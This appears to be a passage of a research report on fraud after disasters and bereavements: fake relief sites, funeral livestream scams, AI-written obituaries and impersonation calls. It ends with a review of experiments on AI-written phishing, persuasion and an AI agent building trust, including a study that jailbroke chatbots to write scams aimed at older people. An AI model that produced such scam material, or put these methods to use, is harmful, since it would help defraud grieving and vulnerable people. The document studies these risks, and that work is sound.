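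The college could still have been right, since anybody could copy the picture and add a payment link, as someone did with the picture of the Greek firefighter. But the scam only had to be plausible for the college to warn students about it. A forecaster who counted the notice as a case of AI-assisted fraud would be counting a scam that the college expected but that may not have happened.

### The false emergency websites

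Investigators have confirmed at least one use of AI in a disaster donation scam. A state attorney general's office investigated the copies of a state's emergency website that GAO described. It told GAO that the copies had a link for donating disaster relief funds and that some also had an AI-generated image of the US vice president.

GAO did not name the state or the disaster. It interviewed officials from three states, choosing Florida and South Carolina because of the aid they received after Helene and California because of the 2025 wildfires. The office was therefore probably in one of those three. GAO also did not date the sites or name the vice president shown, so the report can't be used to work out how many days after a disaster the sites appeared.

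The donation link targeted people who wanted to help, but survivors searching for shelters or aid could also have landed on the sites and believed what they read. The AI image probably made the sites look federally endorsed, but the copied design, which does not require AI, was probably the main reason people believed them. GAO did not explain how the investigators recognized the image as AI-made, although they could presumably have ruled out easily that a vice president had posed for a state's donation page.

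Even with a state investigation, the case has no date, no known victim and no amount.

### Los Angeles and Texas, 2025

Researchers found many suspicious websites after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and the Texas floods of July. The claims about AI are much less well supported. Frankson (2025), an AI consultant in Jamaica, wrote in *How to avoid AI scams after a natural disaster* that hundreds of AI-generated images of devastation circulated after the Texas floods, that many well-meaning people donated and that "many were scammed". The article gives no source for these claims.

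The Oklahoma television station KJRH reported in *Consumers losing millions to phony natural disaster scams created with AI* that deepfake scams had cost more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, then called fake disaster appeals a category that was "hitting wallets hard". The $200 million covers deepfake scams of every kind. The rest of the story relied on a security company's representative, who said that most disaster deepfakes come from overseas and take minutes to make, but didn't identify a specific case.

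Charity complaints accounted for only about $530,000, or 0.06%, of the losses that the FBI tagged as involving AI in 2025. The real amount must be higher, since the tag leaves out cases where the victim never noticed the AI. KJRH's headline would be correct if nine-tenths of the losses from AI-assisted charity scams went untagged, which would put the total at about $5 million, but the station had no evidence of losses that large. The FBI's charity category also includes appeals unrelated to any disaster.

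Fact-checkers did find AI material after other disasters that spring. Eurovision News' *Devastating earthquake spawns fakes, AI-generated emergency services, and protesting Pikachu* covered AI-made depictions of emergency crews that people linked to the March earthquake in Myanmar. After an earthquake off the Turkish coast on 23 April, DW identified a TikTok video of a torn-up street and a collapsed bridge as AI-generated from several details, including a glitch in the top of a streetlamp. The fact-checkers didn't link either item to a request for money.

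### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. By the next day, Full Fact had published a check of an AI video that seemed to show the hurricane from above. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites the case. Aerial footage of a storm contains no request for money or anything else, and the video's maker probably wanted views.

Frankson's article came out on 1 December, nearly five weeks after the storm. He warned Jamaicans about calls in the cloned voices of relatives, deepfake videos of ministers directing donations to a "recovery account", and fake photographs of injured children and flooded towns. He presented these as scams readers were likely to encounter, and reported no cases of them after Melissa.

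The AI consultant's one Jamaican example was a deepfake of the businessman Adam Stewart endorsing a false investment fund, in a video that resembled a newscast. The Jamaican police had warned about it earlier that year, so scammers targeting Jamaicans already had the tools and some practice with them. Netcraft, an internet security company, described phishing and fake charity drives after Melissa. The consultant was writing for Jamaicans and would probably have mentioned an AI-assisted scam of this kind if he had known of one. That he didn't is only weak evidence that there were none, since families who had lost their phones and were clearing mud from their homes had little time to report scams.

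Frankson also advised readers to zoom in, because fake images "fall apart under careful inspection". That was good advice for the 2023 image of a firefighter with six fingers, but it is riskier for donors to rely on now, since a picture with no visible mistakes may still be fake.

### Venezuela, June to August 2026

The Venezuelan earthquakes are the best documented of these disasters, largely because fact-checkers in several countries worked on them from the first days. By 24 July the authorities had counted more than 5,500 dead, according to *Terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), a report by the UN refugee agency (ACNUR). The main events, in local time, were as follows.

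- 24 June, 6.04 p.m.: An earthquake of magnitude 7.2 struck, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed 39 seconds later, as Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026) reported.
- 25 June: Registrations of new earthquake-themed domains peaked.
- 26 June, 12.19 p.m.: Navarro Sorolla (2026), in *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*, described AI-made building collapses and recreated victims for RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster. The earthquakes had happened 42 hours earlier.
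- 26 June, 4.12 p.m.: Descifrado's *Asociación Bancaria alerta sobre falsos canales de recaudación* (2026) carried a warning from Venezuela's banking association about false channels for collecting donations.
- 29 June: Artuch (2026), in *Desinformación sobre la llegada de los rescatistas y las ayudas a Venezuela*, covered an AI image and false messages about the arrival of rescue teams.
- 30 June: The FTC and California's attorney general told donors to check charities before giving, according to El Pregonero's *Refuerzan las alertas por estafas relacionadas con las donaciones para Venezuela* (2026).
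- 4 July: A Venezuelan fact-checking group reported phishing campaigns that exploited announcements about government aid.
- 9 July: Na’a (2026), in *Denuncian cobros de 3,000 dólares por recuperar cuerpos*, reported that families said people were charging them $3,000 to recover bodies and up to $450 to hand them over. On the same day Rigall (2026), in *Esta foto de mujeres rescatadas en los terremotos de Venezuela*, identified a picture of two women embracing on a stretcher as AI-generated.
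- 16 July: Colos (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen de una madre que mantuvo con vida*, found that an AI picture lay behind the story of a mother who had kept three children alive under rubble for 11 days by breastfeeding them.
- 20 July: Brand (2026), in *Donar Seguro ofrece directorio para enviar ayuda confiable a Venezuela*, described a directory of 37 checked relief organisations.
- 17 August: Venezuela's investigative police, the Cicpc, warned of cybercrime connected with the earthquakes, as Últimas Noticias' *Cicpc alertó sobre ciberdelincuencia posterremotos* (2026) reported, 54 days after they struck.

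None of the AI-made items in this list is among the suspected frauds. RTVE and Colos documented invented collapses, victims and rescues, but linked none of them to a payment request. The rescue pictures showed happy endings, which suit someone seeking shares more than someone seeking donations. However, an account that gains followers this way could ask them for money later.

In *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026), the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News reported that some people had launched phishing campaigns against survivors, taking advantage of official statements that promised aid without explaining how to get it. This resembles Kerr County, where identity theft attempts doubled after the authorities announced relief. The phishing messages may well have been AI-written, but the group did not examine that.

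One appeal from the first two days shows that it can be hard to tell even whether a message is fraudulent. Maldita.es' *Piden ayuda para un hombre, su madre de 84 años* (2026) recorded a WhatsApp message, partly in English and partly in Spanish, asking for PayPal donations of as little as €1 for a friend called Ernesto, his 84-year-old mother and his disabled sister. The Spanish fact-checkers filed it under scams but marked it as not yet investigated. Either a scammer or a worried friend of a real Ernesto could have written it. Its clumsy mixture of languages makes an AI author less likely but doesn't show who sent it.

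Charging families to recover bodies is a different kind of abuse, because it requires someone on the spot who controls access to the dead. If that person takes $3,000 and does recover the body, the charge is closer to extortion than to a scam. An unofficial tally in early July put the number of missing at 41,000, so a great many families could have received such a demand. Nothing in Na'a's report involved AI.

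The US alerts of 30 June were general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Shares Safe Giving Tips to Avoid Charity Fraud* (2026) listed look-alike web addresses, pressure from telemarketers and donations by QR code, but did not name a fraudulent Venezuelan appeal or mention AI. The alerts, issued six days after the earthquakes, confirm that officials expected fraud, but should not count as observed cases.

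### Fakes that AI did not make

Some of the false Venezuelan material was older and simpler than it looked. One video appeared to show two towers crashing into each other during the earthquakes. Payne (2026) reported in *FAKE Video Shows Two Towers Crashing Into Each Other During Venezuela Earthquakes* that a detection tool rated it 98.6% "likely to be AI-generated", but added that it appeared to be a physics simulation or computer-generated effect. Soch Fact Check got a score of 97.2% for the same clip from the detector Hive Moderation.

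The clip came from the video game Teardown. A user had posted it on YouTube on 2 October 2023, with a title that called it an earthquake simulation. Both scores correctly indicated that the towers weren't real, but wrongly indicated that AI had generated them. An analyst who used a detector to count AI-made disaster videos would have included this one, and perhaps many other game clips and special effects. The date of the original upload was much better evidence than either score.

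PolitiFact found people passing off old videos and photographs as scenes from Venezuela. Scammers also reuse old images, such as the 2018 photograph in the TikTok appeals for Türkiye. Real but misdated pictures are freely available after any large disaster, so an increase in false images does not by itself mean that people are using more AI.

Cazadores de Fake News called the wave of false content the largest it had ever documented. It judged that most of the content came from ordinary users, some of them trying to damage the government, rather than from coordinated campaigns. The worst immediate harm it described came from a false tsunami alert and involved no money. Residents of La Guaira, the hardest-hit state, spread the alert, which sent people fleeing until fact-checkers and the authorities debunked it.

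Honest people also used AI. Elías Haig, a Venezuelan student in the United States, built a site with AI features to compile reports of missing people. He expected fakes from the start, and on 25 June he took the site down and passed its reports to larger sites. His site would have looked much like a scam to a screening tool because it was new, named after the earthquake, and built in a hurry by an unknown person, partly with AI.

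### How common, and how profitable

| Case | AI material | When it appeared | Link to a request for money | Known takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye and Syria, 2023 | Picture of a firefighter | Picture after 2 days, scam account after 4 | Cryptocurrency addresses in the appeal | None reported |
| Helene, 2024 | Picture of a girl with a puppy | Within about two weeks | Warnings only | None reported |
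| Copies of a state website | Image of the vice president | Not given | Donation link on the site | Unknown to investigators |
| Texas floods, 2025 | "Hundreds" of images | Not given | Assertion without a source | None reported |
| Melissa, 2025 | Video of the storm | Within 1 day | None | None reported |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Collapses, victims and rescues | Within 42 hours | None shown | None reported |

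These cases best support the prediction that AI images will very probably be circulating within two days of the next major disaster that gets worldwide attention. They provide much less evidence about when fraud using those images begins, because only the Turkish appeal has both a date and a payment address.

Case reports also cannot show how common AI-assisted disaster scams are. Fact-checkers look for content that many people are sharing, so they may never see a phishing email sent to 5,000 survivors. They also find it easier to examine pictures than writing. The 112 items in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* were 66 videos and 46 images. The collection included no AI-written appeals, although writing is probably the easiest task for a scammer to hand over to AI.

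The number of reports is also misleading. Full Fact, 404 Media, Futurism and Georgia Highlands College all wrote about the same girl and puppy, so someone counting news stories could easily record four cases instead of one. Reporters also have a reason to choose AI cases over ordinary ones. Suppose that 1,000 fake appeals follow a hurricane and 50 of them use AI images. If journalists write about five appeals and pick four because of the AI, 80% of the appeals in the news will use AI, compared with 5% of all the fake appeals.

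It is even harder to tell whether AI increased takings. None of these reports identifies a donor who lost money to an appeal with AI material, so there is no sum to compare with the $400 or less that @TurkeyRelief took from strangers. Even a known sum would not show AI's effect, because takings also depend on how many people saw the appeal and how much attention the disaster was getting. A fair test would show the same appeal to two similar groups, with an AI picture for one and a real picture for the other.

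The person behind the firefighter appeal may have gained almost nothing from AI. They copied a picture that Kotridis had already made and posted for free, and a news photograph of a real rescue would have cost just as little.

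## Case reports of fraud after individual deaths

Fact-checkers seldom look into individual deaths, so the evidence on bereavement scams comes mostly from relatives, funeral directors and a few reporters who followed the links. Their accounts often include how many days after the death or funeral the scammer made contact, which few of the disaster reports do. They also include the clearest admission of AI use, from a man who uses ChatGPT to write obituaries for his website. Most visitors to sites like his probably lose time but no money.

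### The fake funeral livestream

Many funeral homes stream services for mourners who can't attend, and scammers now imitate these streams. Consumer and Business Services, a South Australian government agency, says streaming has grown since the Covid-19 pandemic. 404 Media's *Fake Funeral Live Stream Scams Are All Over Facebook* and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) described most of the scammers' method, and people in the funeral trade described the rest.

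1. The scammers copy the dead person's name and photograph, and the date and time of the service, from a genuine announcement.
2. They set up a Facebook group or account in the dead person's memory.
3. They send friend requests to relatives and friends, or wait for mourners to join, and post a link to the supposed livestream.
4. The link leads to a website that asks for card details. Some of the Facebook pages also ask for donations in the dead person's name.

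Scammers give different reasons for the payment. *You should never be asked to pay to watch a funeral livestream*, advice from the NAFD, a British association of funeral directors, described sites that take card details to secure a "booking". In New Zealand, some scammers ask for money "to support the family" and let mourners think it buys access to the stream.

The initial charge is usually small. A celebrant in Suffolk told the BBC, in *Scammers target mourners with fake virtual funerals*, that his clients had faced a charge of £15, and he feared that the scammers would then use the card details to take more. One KrebsOnSecurity reader opened a "free" account on a fake funeral-streaming site and was immediately asked to pay $1. Another recognised the payment page from fake film-streaming sites and said that those sites later billed the card $43 every two weeks. These readers' comments are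 unverified, but if they are right, some victims will notice the larger loss only on a card statement, well after the funeral.

Alastair Hebberd, a funeral director in Nelson, New Zealand, saw about eight of these scams in a year, the NZ Herald reported. About ten minutes before one service, the family came to him very upset because they thought he had set up the page to charge viewers. He believed that scammers chose younger people with many Facebook friends, or people well known in the community. That makes commercial sense, since a fake page takes as much work to set up for 40 mourners as for 800. But eight cases are few, and scams at smaller funerals may go unreported because fewer people might spot the fake page and tell the funeral director.

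We would need the number of funerals Hebberd held to turn his figure into a rate. If he held 200, scammers targeted 4% of them, and if he held 400, 2%. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the head of the Funeral Directors' Association knew of about 50 funeral businesses that had dealt with the scam, but it didn't give the number of funerals either.

Each scam has only the few days between the death notice and the funeral to work. Scammers can't copy an announcement before the family publishes it, and few people will pay for a livestream of a service that has finished. This makes the timing easier to forecast than that of almost any disaster scam, but it leaves little time to stop the scam. When a woman in Wellington reported a fake page for a young relative's funeral, Facebook replied that the page did not break its community standards.

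Scammers can move on to another death after a funeral. KrebsOnSecurity found groups for past services as well as upcoming ones, and one reader described an account that replaced its photographs with those of another person who had died. One fake stream led to a website whose domain was registered in November 2023, about ten months before the report.

That domain shared an internet address with nearly 6,000 others. Sites at the same address linked to Facebook groups for graduations, weddings and rodeos as well as funerals, and scammers had copied a Massachusetts police department's community event. These operators seem to target any event with a date and an audience, so their activity could grow or shrink without any change in the number of deaths. Neither 404 Media nor KrebsOnSecurity connected the scheme to AI, and copying a photograph and a date doesn't require it.

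### Obituaries written by AI

CNET's *Digital Grave-Robbing* describes the death of the reporter's sister, Jamie, who died of lymphoma one morning. That afternoon, an aunt found an obituary online that gave the cause of death as autism, described a funeral that had not yet happened and called Jamie's death a loss to the music community. It also contained some accurate details about her character and health, probably taken from Facebook posts.

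The publishers of such pages find deaths by looking for sudden public interest. CNET's reporter repeatedly saw a dozen accounts share links to AI-written obituaries within hours of a relative announcing a death on Facebook. *Are Scammers Using AI to Enhance Fake Obituary Sites?*, by the security company Secureworks, found that scammers also monitor Google search trends. In one case it examined, someone posted a short notice on social media about a death in February 2024, and within 48 hours six sites carried long tributes with different wording but the same few facts. Secureworks inferred from the text that AI had probably expanded the notice. The publishers had not admitted this, but a language model can easily produce six such versions.

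A man in Nigeria who gave his name as Harry John admitted to CNET that he used ChatGPT whenever he wrote about a death, published the result on his own site and shared it through several Facebook accounts. He also paid one other person to spread the links. CNET put his income at about $100 a week. John said he focused on popular or famous people, and CNET noticed that the deaths of the people on his site had attracted a lot of activity on Facebook. This fits Hebberd's impression of how livestream scammers choose funerals. The size of the online audience may therefore predict both schemes better than the dead person's age does.

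Chatbots' refusals may do little to stop this. When a computer science professor asked ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot to write his own obituary, all three refused because they could find no other reports of his death. But John says he starts with news he has already found and uses ChatGPT to rework it.

Whether a site like his commits a scam depends on how it makes money.

| Source of income | Who is deceived about money | Classification |
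|---|---|---|
| Advertisements beside an inaccurate obituary | Nobody, if the visitors are real | Exploitation |
| Automated visits that inflate the audience | Advertisers | Fraud, but not a scam on mourners |
| False virus warnings that lead to paid software | Visitors who buy it | Scam |
| Donations "in honour of" the dead person that the site keeps | Donors | Scam |
| Virtual candles and memorial trees | Depends on what buyers believe the family receives | Disputed |

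The false virus warnings that Secureworks saw linked to genuine antivirus products and earned the scammers a commission on each subscription, but the researchers found no malware. Ontario's bereavement regulator warned that some sites might be collecting donations and keeping them, Boston 25 News reported. The sites usually make money from advertising. One researcher told CNET that he would still call this a scam because it takes money out of the advertising business unethically. Under GAO's definitions, it is at most fraud against advertisers, since a mourner who reads a false obituary has not paid anything.

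It is harder to say whether the candles are fraud. CNET's reporter paid $8 to light one for Jamie for a month on Echovita, a Canadian site that gathers obituaries. The company said it set aside half the money for families, who could claim it with a document such as a death certificate, but it would not tell CNET how much it had paid out. CNET concluded that this was probably not technically a scam, which seems right as long as buyers know they are paying for a candle rather than making a donation. Families had already won $20 million in damages from the company's president over an earlier site, but for copyright infringement, not fraud.

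Nobody has a good count of the sites that publish AI-written obituaries. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, listed 49 unreliable AI-generated news sites in May 2023 and 1,200 by the time of CNET's investigation in 2025, but its list isn't limited to obituaries. CNET's reporter found more than 20 sites that published them. AI has made each page cheaper to write, but it didn't create the business, since the owner of a Los Angeles computer shop had seen obituary scams in 2019. Google announced measures against this kind of spam in March 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Why AI Obituary Scams Are a Cyber-Risk for Businesses*. A year later, CNET still found AI obituaries at the top of search results, though legitimate pages usually replaced them after a day or two.

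Some of the obituaries are for people who are still alive. In RNZ's *An American journalist read her own obituary online*, a reporter described her shock at finding one about herself. Other scammers invent a death to steal passwords. In October 2026, a sheriff in Washington state warned about Facebook posts that tagged several friends of the supposed victim and sent them to a fake login page, KIRO 7 reported. The scammers then used each stolen account to send the death notice to all of its owner's friends.

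### Calls about bills and benefits

Phone scams target close family rather than friends. Fox News described three in which the caller claimed to represent the funeral home. In one, a Florida woman got a call the day after her husband died, demanding $5,000 for his cremation, with half to be paid by phone app. The funeral home had published his obituary on the day he died. In another, a San Diego widow got a call a week after her husband's death from what looked like the mortuary's number. The caller wanted $4,990 for an "insurance fee" but said a $50 deposit would do for now.

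In Alabama, a scammer phoned a widow while she was fixing her husband's hair before his wake. Her son handed the phone to the funeral director, and the caller claimed to be the owner, Blake Chandler. The director was Chandler's sister, and the caller hung up when she told him so. The scammer needed only a name and a false caller ID to impersonate Chandler. Fox News, which reported the case, did not mention any use of AI.

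All three attempts failed, so the cases can't show how often the method works. People who paid may be less willing to give their names to a reporter, which is probably why the known loss, the $2,000 sent to "Craig", came to light through a funeral director. The FTC called the scheme new in June 2023, and a Georgia coroner was still warning families about it in 2026, according to AM 1180 Radio's *Chattooga County Coroner Warns Families About Funeral Home Impersonation Scam*.

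In the documented cases, callers who phoned after the funeral tended to offer money rather than demand it. News-Topic's *Scammers target veteran's widow* reported that a North Carolina woman told the federal government of her husband's death two days after it happened. The day after his funeral, she got a call that seemed to come from the number she had used to report the death. A woman calling herself Sara said the widow had reported it too late, then transferred her to "Angela", who described a $30,000 life insurance policy. AARP interviewed Janet, who got a call five days after the funeral from someone who claimed to be from the state retirement office and mentioned a $50,000 policy. Janet replied that she had been about to phone that office herself.

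These callers seem to match their stories to the paperwork the family is expecting. Before the funeral, relatives expect a bill, and afterwards they expect to deal with pensions and insurance. Half a dozen cases are too few to establish this, but contractor scams follow repair work in much the same way. If the pattern holds, the funeral date would predict which story a family will hear better than the date of death would.

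The offer often leads to a request for money or bank details. Someone posing as a veterans' official told a Kentucky widow that her husband's policy had lapsed and that she could revive it by paying two years of premiums with a prepaid gift card, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Obituary Scam*. She refused. Frølich reported in October 2026 that callers in Denmark have posed as the national benefits agency and promised an inheritance, a tax refund or a pension payment. They ask for the card number and security code, then tell the victim to approve the promised payment with MitID, the Danish digital ID, but the victim is actually approving the scammers' purchases. Police said that the typical victims were about 80 to 90, much older than the friends and followers whom the livestream scammers target.

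In Belgium, the funeral company Dela runs a memorial site where people leave condolences. Over three months it received 130 reports of suspicious messages among about 45,000, or about one in 350, according to The Brussels Times' *New online scam targeting mourners takes hold in Belgium*. The senders often posed as lawyers or insurers, and one claimed to know of a life insurance policy in the dead person's name. The share of families affected could be much higher. If each death drew 30 messages, the 45,000 messages would cover 1,500 deaths, and as many as 130 of those families (nearly 9%) would have had a suspicious one. Families may also have believed some of the messages and never reported them.

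Other callers invent debts. *Obituary Scams Target Grieving Families* (2020), from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, described thieves who read death notices and phone relatives about an unpaid bill. Others brought goods to the door and demanded payment, claiming the dead person had ordered them. In the $7,000 tax case, the scammers said they had helped the widow's late husband hide income from the tax authorities. O'Connell wrote that they had used AI to search obituaries for her name, but the only named source was a spokesperson for Truecaller, which sells caller identification, and the article did not explain how anyone knew AI had been used. The Los Angeles warning described thieves doing the same kind of search more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. AI could let a scammer extract the names of survivors from thousands of notices a day, which would expose more people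 to fraud, but none of these cases shows that this happened.

### Stolen identities, new friends and familiar voices

Thieves who use a dead person's identity can wait longer because the owner will never notice an unfamiliar bill. AARP describes this "ghosting" without giving a dated case, but the US tax calendar limits when a thief can claim a false refund. A return for the year of death can be filed from late January of the following year and is usually due in mid-April. A thief could therefore file about a month after a death in late December, or up to fifteen months after one in early January.

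Romance and investment scams probably come later still, because the scammer needs time to win trust and the survivor may not have the inheritance yet. AARP describes strangers who pose as long-lost friends of the dead person and contact the surviving spouse to share memories. Fox News' *Criminals impersonating loved ones by phone in disturbing scam* warned that scammers can match an obituary with commercial databases and find a widow's address and phone number within days. It also described "pig butchering", in which a long online romance turns into an investment pitch. Neither source dated an approach to a widow or widower, so the speed of the database search doesn't show when the romance begins. AI could plausibly write months of affectionate messages, but its use in these cases is an assumption.

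The evidence on voice clones is no better. WSOC-TV's *‘The crying. The theatrics’* (July 2026) reported a case that did not involve a death. A man in the station's area received a call from someone posing as a relative he had raised. The caller claimed to have been in a crash and to need money urgently for legal fees. The man said the voice sounded "just like him". It may have been a clone, but a stranger sobbing over the phone can also be convincing.

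A public recording of a funeral may contain several minutes of named relatives speaking, and an obituary posted with it may explain how they are related. A scammer could use the two to clone a grandson's voice and call his elderly, widowed grandmother. None of the documented cases involves such a call, so it belongs in a forecast as a possibility rather than a trend.

### From the first day to the second year

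| Time | Scheme | Basis for the timing | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours to two days | AI-written obituaries | CNET's family case; six sites in the Secureworks case | Shown |
| First day to the funeral | Funeral-home impersonation | Calls one day after a death, a week after another, and just before a wake | None reported |
| From the notice to the funeral | Fake livestream | Dates in the copied notice | None reported |
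| First week after the funeral | Offers of insurance or benefits | Calls one day and five days after funerals | None reported |
| Undated, perhaps weeks to months | False debts and tax demands | Cases without dates | Assumed |
| One to fifteen months | Tax refund claimed in the dead person's name | US filing calendar | None reported |
| Months, into the second year | Romance and investment scams | Time needed to build trust and settle an estate | Assumed |
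| Any time | Voice clone of a relative | No case linked to a death | Assumed |

The timeline is best documented up to the week after the funeral, when funeral directors are still in touch with the family. Someone who loses money to a fake suitor fourteen months later will probably report a romance scam and may never mention the death. Bereavement scams could continue through the second year with hardly any recorded as such, so the lack of late cases is weak evidence that the risk has passed.

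A disaster affects thousands of people at once, whereas deaths are spread fairly evenly over the year. Industry figures that CNET cited for 2024 add up to about 3.1 million deaths in the United States, or 8,400 a day. If scammers targeted 1% of the families, they would target 84 a day, or nearly 590 a week. At the same rate, the 135 deaths in the Texas floods of July 2025 would have added one or two families. So a disaster can cause a large surge in false relief appeals without any visible change in bereavement scams.

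Bereavement scams can surge even when death rates don't, because scammers can use a new method on many funerals at once. Hebberd's clients first encountered fake livestreams about a year before RNZ's February 2025 report. Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, recorded a 34% rise in reports of livestream scams between July 2023 and June 2024, though that figure was not limited to funerals. Death rates can't explain a rise of that size. A forecaster would learn more from the first reports of a method in other countries than from the number of obituaries.

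Among bereavement scams, those that follow the death of a widely known person most resemble scams after a disaster. CNET found that the more people post about a death, the more fake obituaries appear, and that traffic to them peaks within hours or days. The death of someone with 50 online friends may attract one fake obituary, while a death in the national news could attract hundreds, which compete for the same searches until established news sites displace them.

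## Experiments on what AI adds to deception

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people two versions of the same deception, one made with AI and one without, and compare how many fall for each. Case reports don't allow that comparison. AI could help scammers make more attempts, which would raise exposure. It could also raise susceptibility by making each attempt more convincing, fitting each message to its recipient, or keeping up long conversations that used to need human staff. Researchers have tested parts of each of these, but no study recruited people because they had just lost a home or a relative.

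### More convincing writing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The participants thought they were signing up for targeted marketing. The researchers split them at random into four groups of about 25, emailed them, and counted who clicked a link.

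| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

The AI easily beat the spam but only matched the experts. With 25 people in a group and a measured rate of 54%, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%, so the experiment was too small to show that the two were equal. In similar tests a year earlier, AI needed human help to match the experts. If progress has continued at that pace, AI might well beat the experts in a repeat with current models.

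*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is the best-known test on older people, but it did not compare AI-written emails with human-written ones. Working with Reuters journalists, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer got between one and three AI-written emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, and 12 of the 268 emails (4.5%) succeeded. Because the sample is small, the true share of people who would click could be from about 6% to 18%. One successful email offered a free coffee from a business that was "giving back to the community" through charity work.

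The gap between 11% and 54% does not show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the 2024 AI emails drew on research into each recipient, while the older volunteers got templates. The 2025 result shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, as human-written phishing had for years.

Unlike those two studies, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested requests for money, though the sums were tiny. In two online experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to six real cancer charities. They could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves, and the researchers didn't tell them who had written which post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. People with academic training in behavioural science wrote the others in the first experiment, and members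 of the public competing for a cash prize wrote them in the second.

In the first experiment, an AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus on average and a human-written one 12.7%, so the AI posts raised 12% more. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, a gain of 27%. Because all six posts competed for the same ten cents, part of that gain came from the other charities, and an AI-written appeal might gain less if a donor saw it on its own. Professional fundraisers might also have written better posts. A scammer can copy a genuine appeal from a real charity, and nobody has tested AI writing against that.

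### More messages for less work

The largest measured difference between AI and human work is in cost. Heiding and colleagues needed about 23 minutes to research one target by hand and another ten to write the email. Their AI tool did both for roughly four cents. For 1,000 recipients, the manual method would take about 560 hours, while the AI tool would cost about $40. They calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

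A disaster scam may not need a separate message for each target. The human experts in the same study wrote one email, about research jobs, for all 25 people in their group. A text telling everyone in a flooded county that FEMA needs to confirm their bank details takes a few minutes to write, whether it goes to 100 people or 100,000. AI saves far more work on schemes that do need separate messages, such as a text to each widow that names her husband and his funeral home. It also removes the cost of translation, which matters after a disaster like the Venezuelan earthquakes, when scammers in one country can appeal to donors in many others. Heiding and Lermen add that AI can word every email differently, which defeats filters that look for known wording.

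These are savings in time, and an experiment can't show whether scammers use that time to send more messages. Scammers also still need accounts to receive the money.

Chatbots that refuse to write scams could limit how much AI saves scammers. Heiding and Lermen sent six leading models a total of 240 requests for scam material aimed at older people. The requests fell into four types, from blunt to disguised. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request. These percentages are rough because each model received ten requests of each type, and the companies have since had more than a year to change their models.

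Better refusals would help less than these figures suggest, because a model often can't tell how a text will be used. An honest relief appeal and a fake one may differ only in the account number. The chatbots that refused to write a living professor's obituary were checking a fact, but a request for a moving appeal after an earthquake contains no fact to check.

### Messages fitted to the recipient

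Personal detail makes people trust a message, but it is less clear whether this makes more of them act. When Heiding and colleagues asked participants why an email had seemed trustworthy, about 40% in the AI groups mentioned its personal relevance, compared with about 20% in the experts' group and nobody in the spam group. But the experts' single email drew as many clicks as the individually researched emails.

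In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people recruited online rated AI-written emails that drew on a target's public social media posts. They found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from past attacks and, on average, slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. The AI emails were both newly written and better informed about the target, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better writing from the effect of personal details. Participants also rated the emails in a survey, where it is easier to stay calm than when opening an email at work. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varies only the amount of workplace detail, comparing AI-written messages at four levels, but it too measures what people say they would do rather than what they click.

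Caffier and colleagues ran two experiments with posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailoring made no significant difference in the first, but in the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%. Posts tailored to the wrong sort of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones in both experiments. The mismatch lowered readers' persuasiveness ratings more for AI-written posts than for human-written ones.

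Wrong details could therefore reduce the number of people a scammer deceives. The 2024 AI tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. Someone with a public profile and an unusual name is easy to research. For the bereaved, the obituary already contains most of the information a scammer needs, and it is usually accurate.

### Conversations that last for weeks

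AI's most striking result comes from a test of the long conversations that romance and investment scams depend on. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers chatted by text with two strangers for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a university employee trained for six hours in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that paused, made typing errors and went offline at night. Both tried to build trust, and on the seventh day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. They also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

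Those percentages correspond to ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people obeyed both, which the published figures don't show. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so about 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool in the AI's case and a puzzle game in the human's, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

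The human partners were also amateurs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners had neither the months of practice nor the desperation of people working in a scam compound. The AI may also have succeeded because it always had time. One volunteer called it "a very good listener", which a bored employee texting between other duties may not have been. A scammer handling dozens of victims at once is probably more like that employee, so the AI's advantage may carry over to real scams. But the volunteers had promised to keep talking for a week, whereas most people can ignore a message from a stranger.

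The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, all by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the software. Senior staff also handled the final request for money themselves. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to remove the cost barrier, and this may already have happened.

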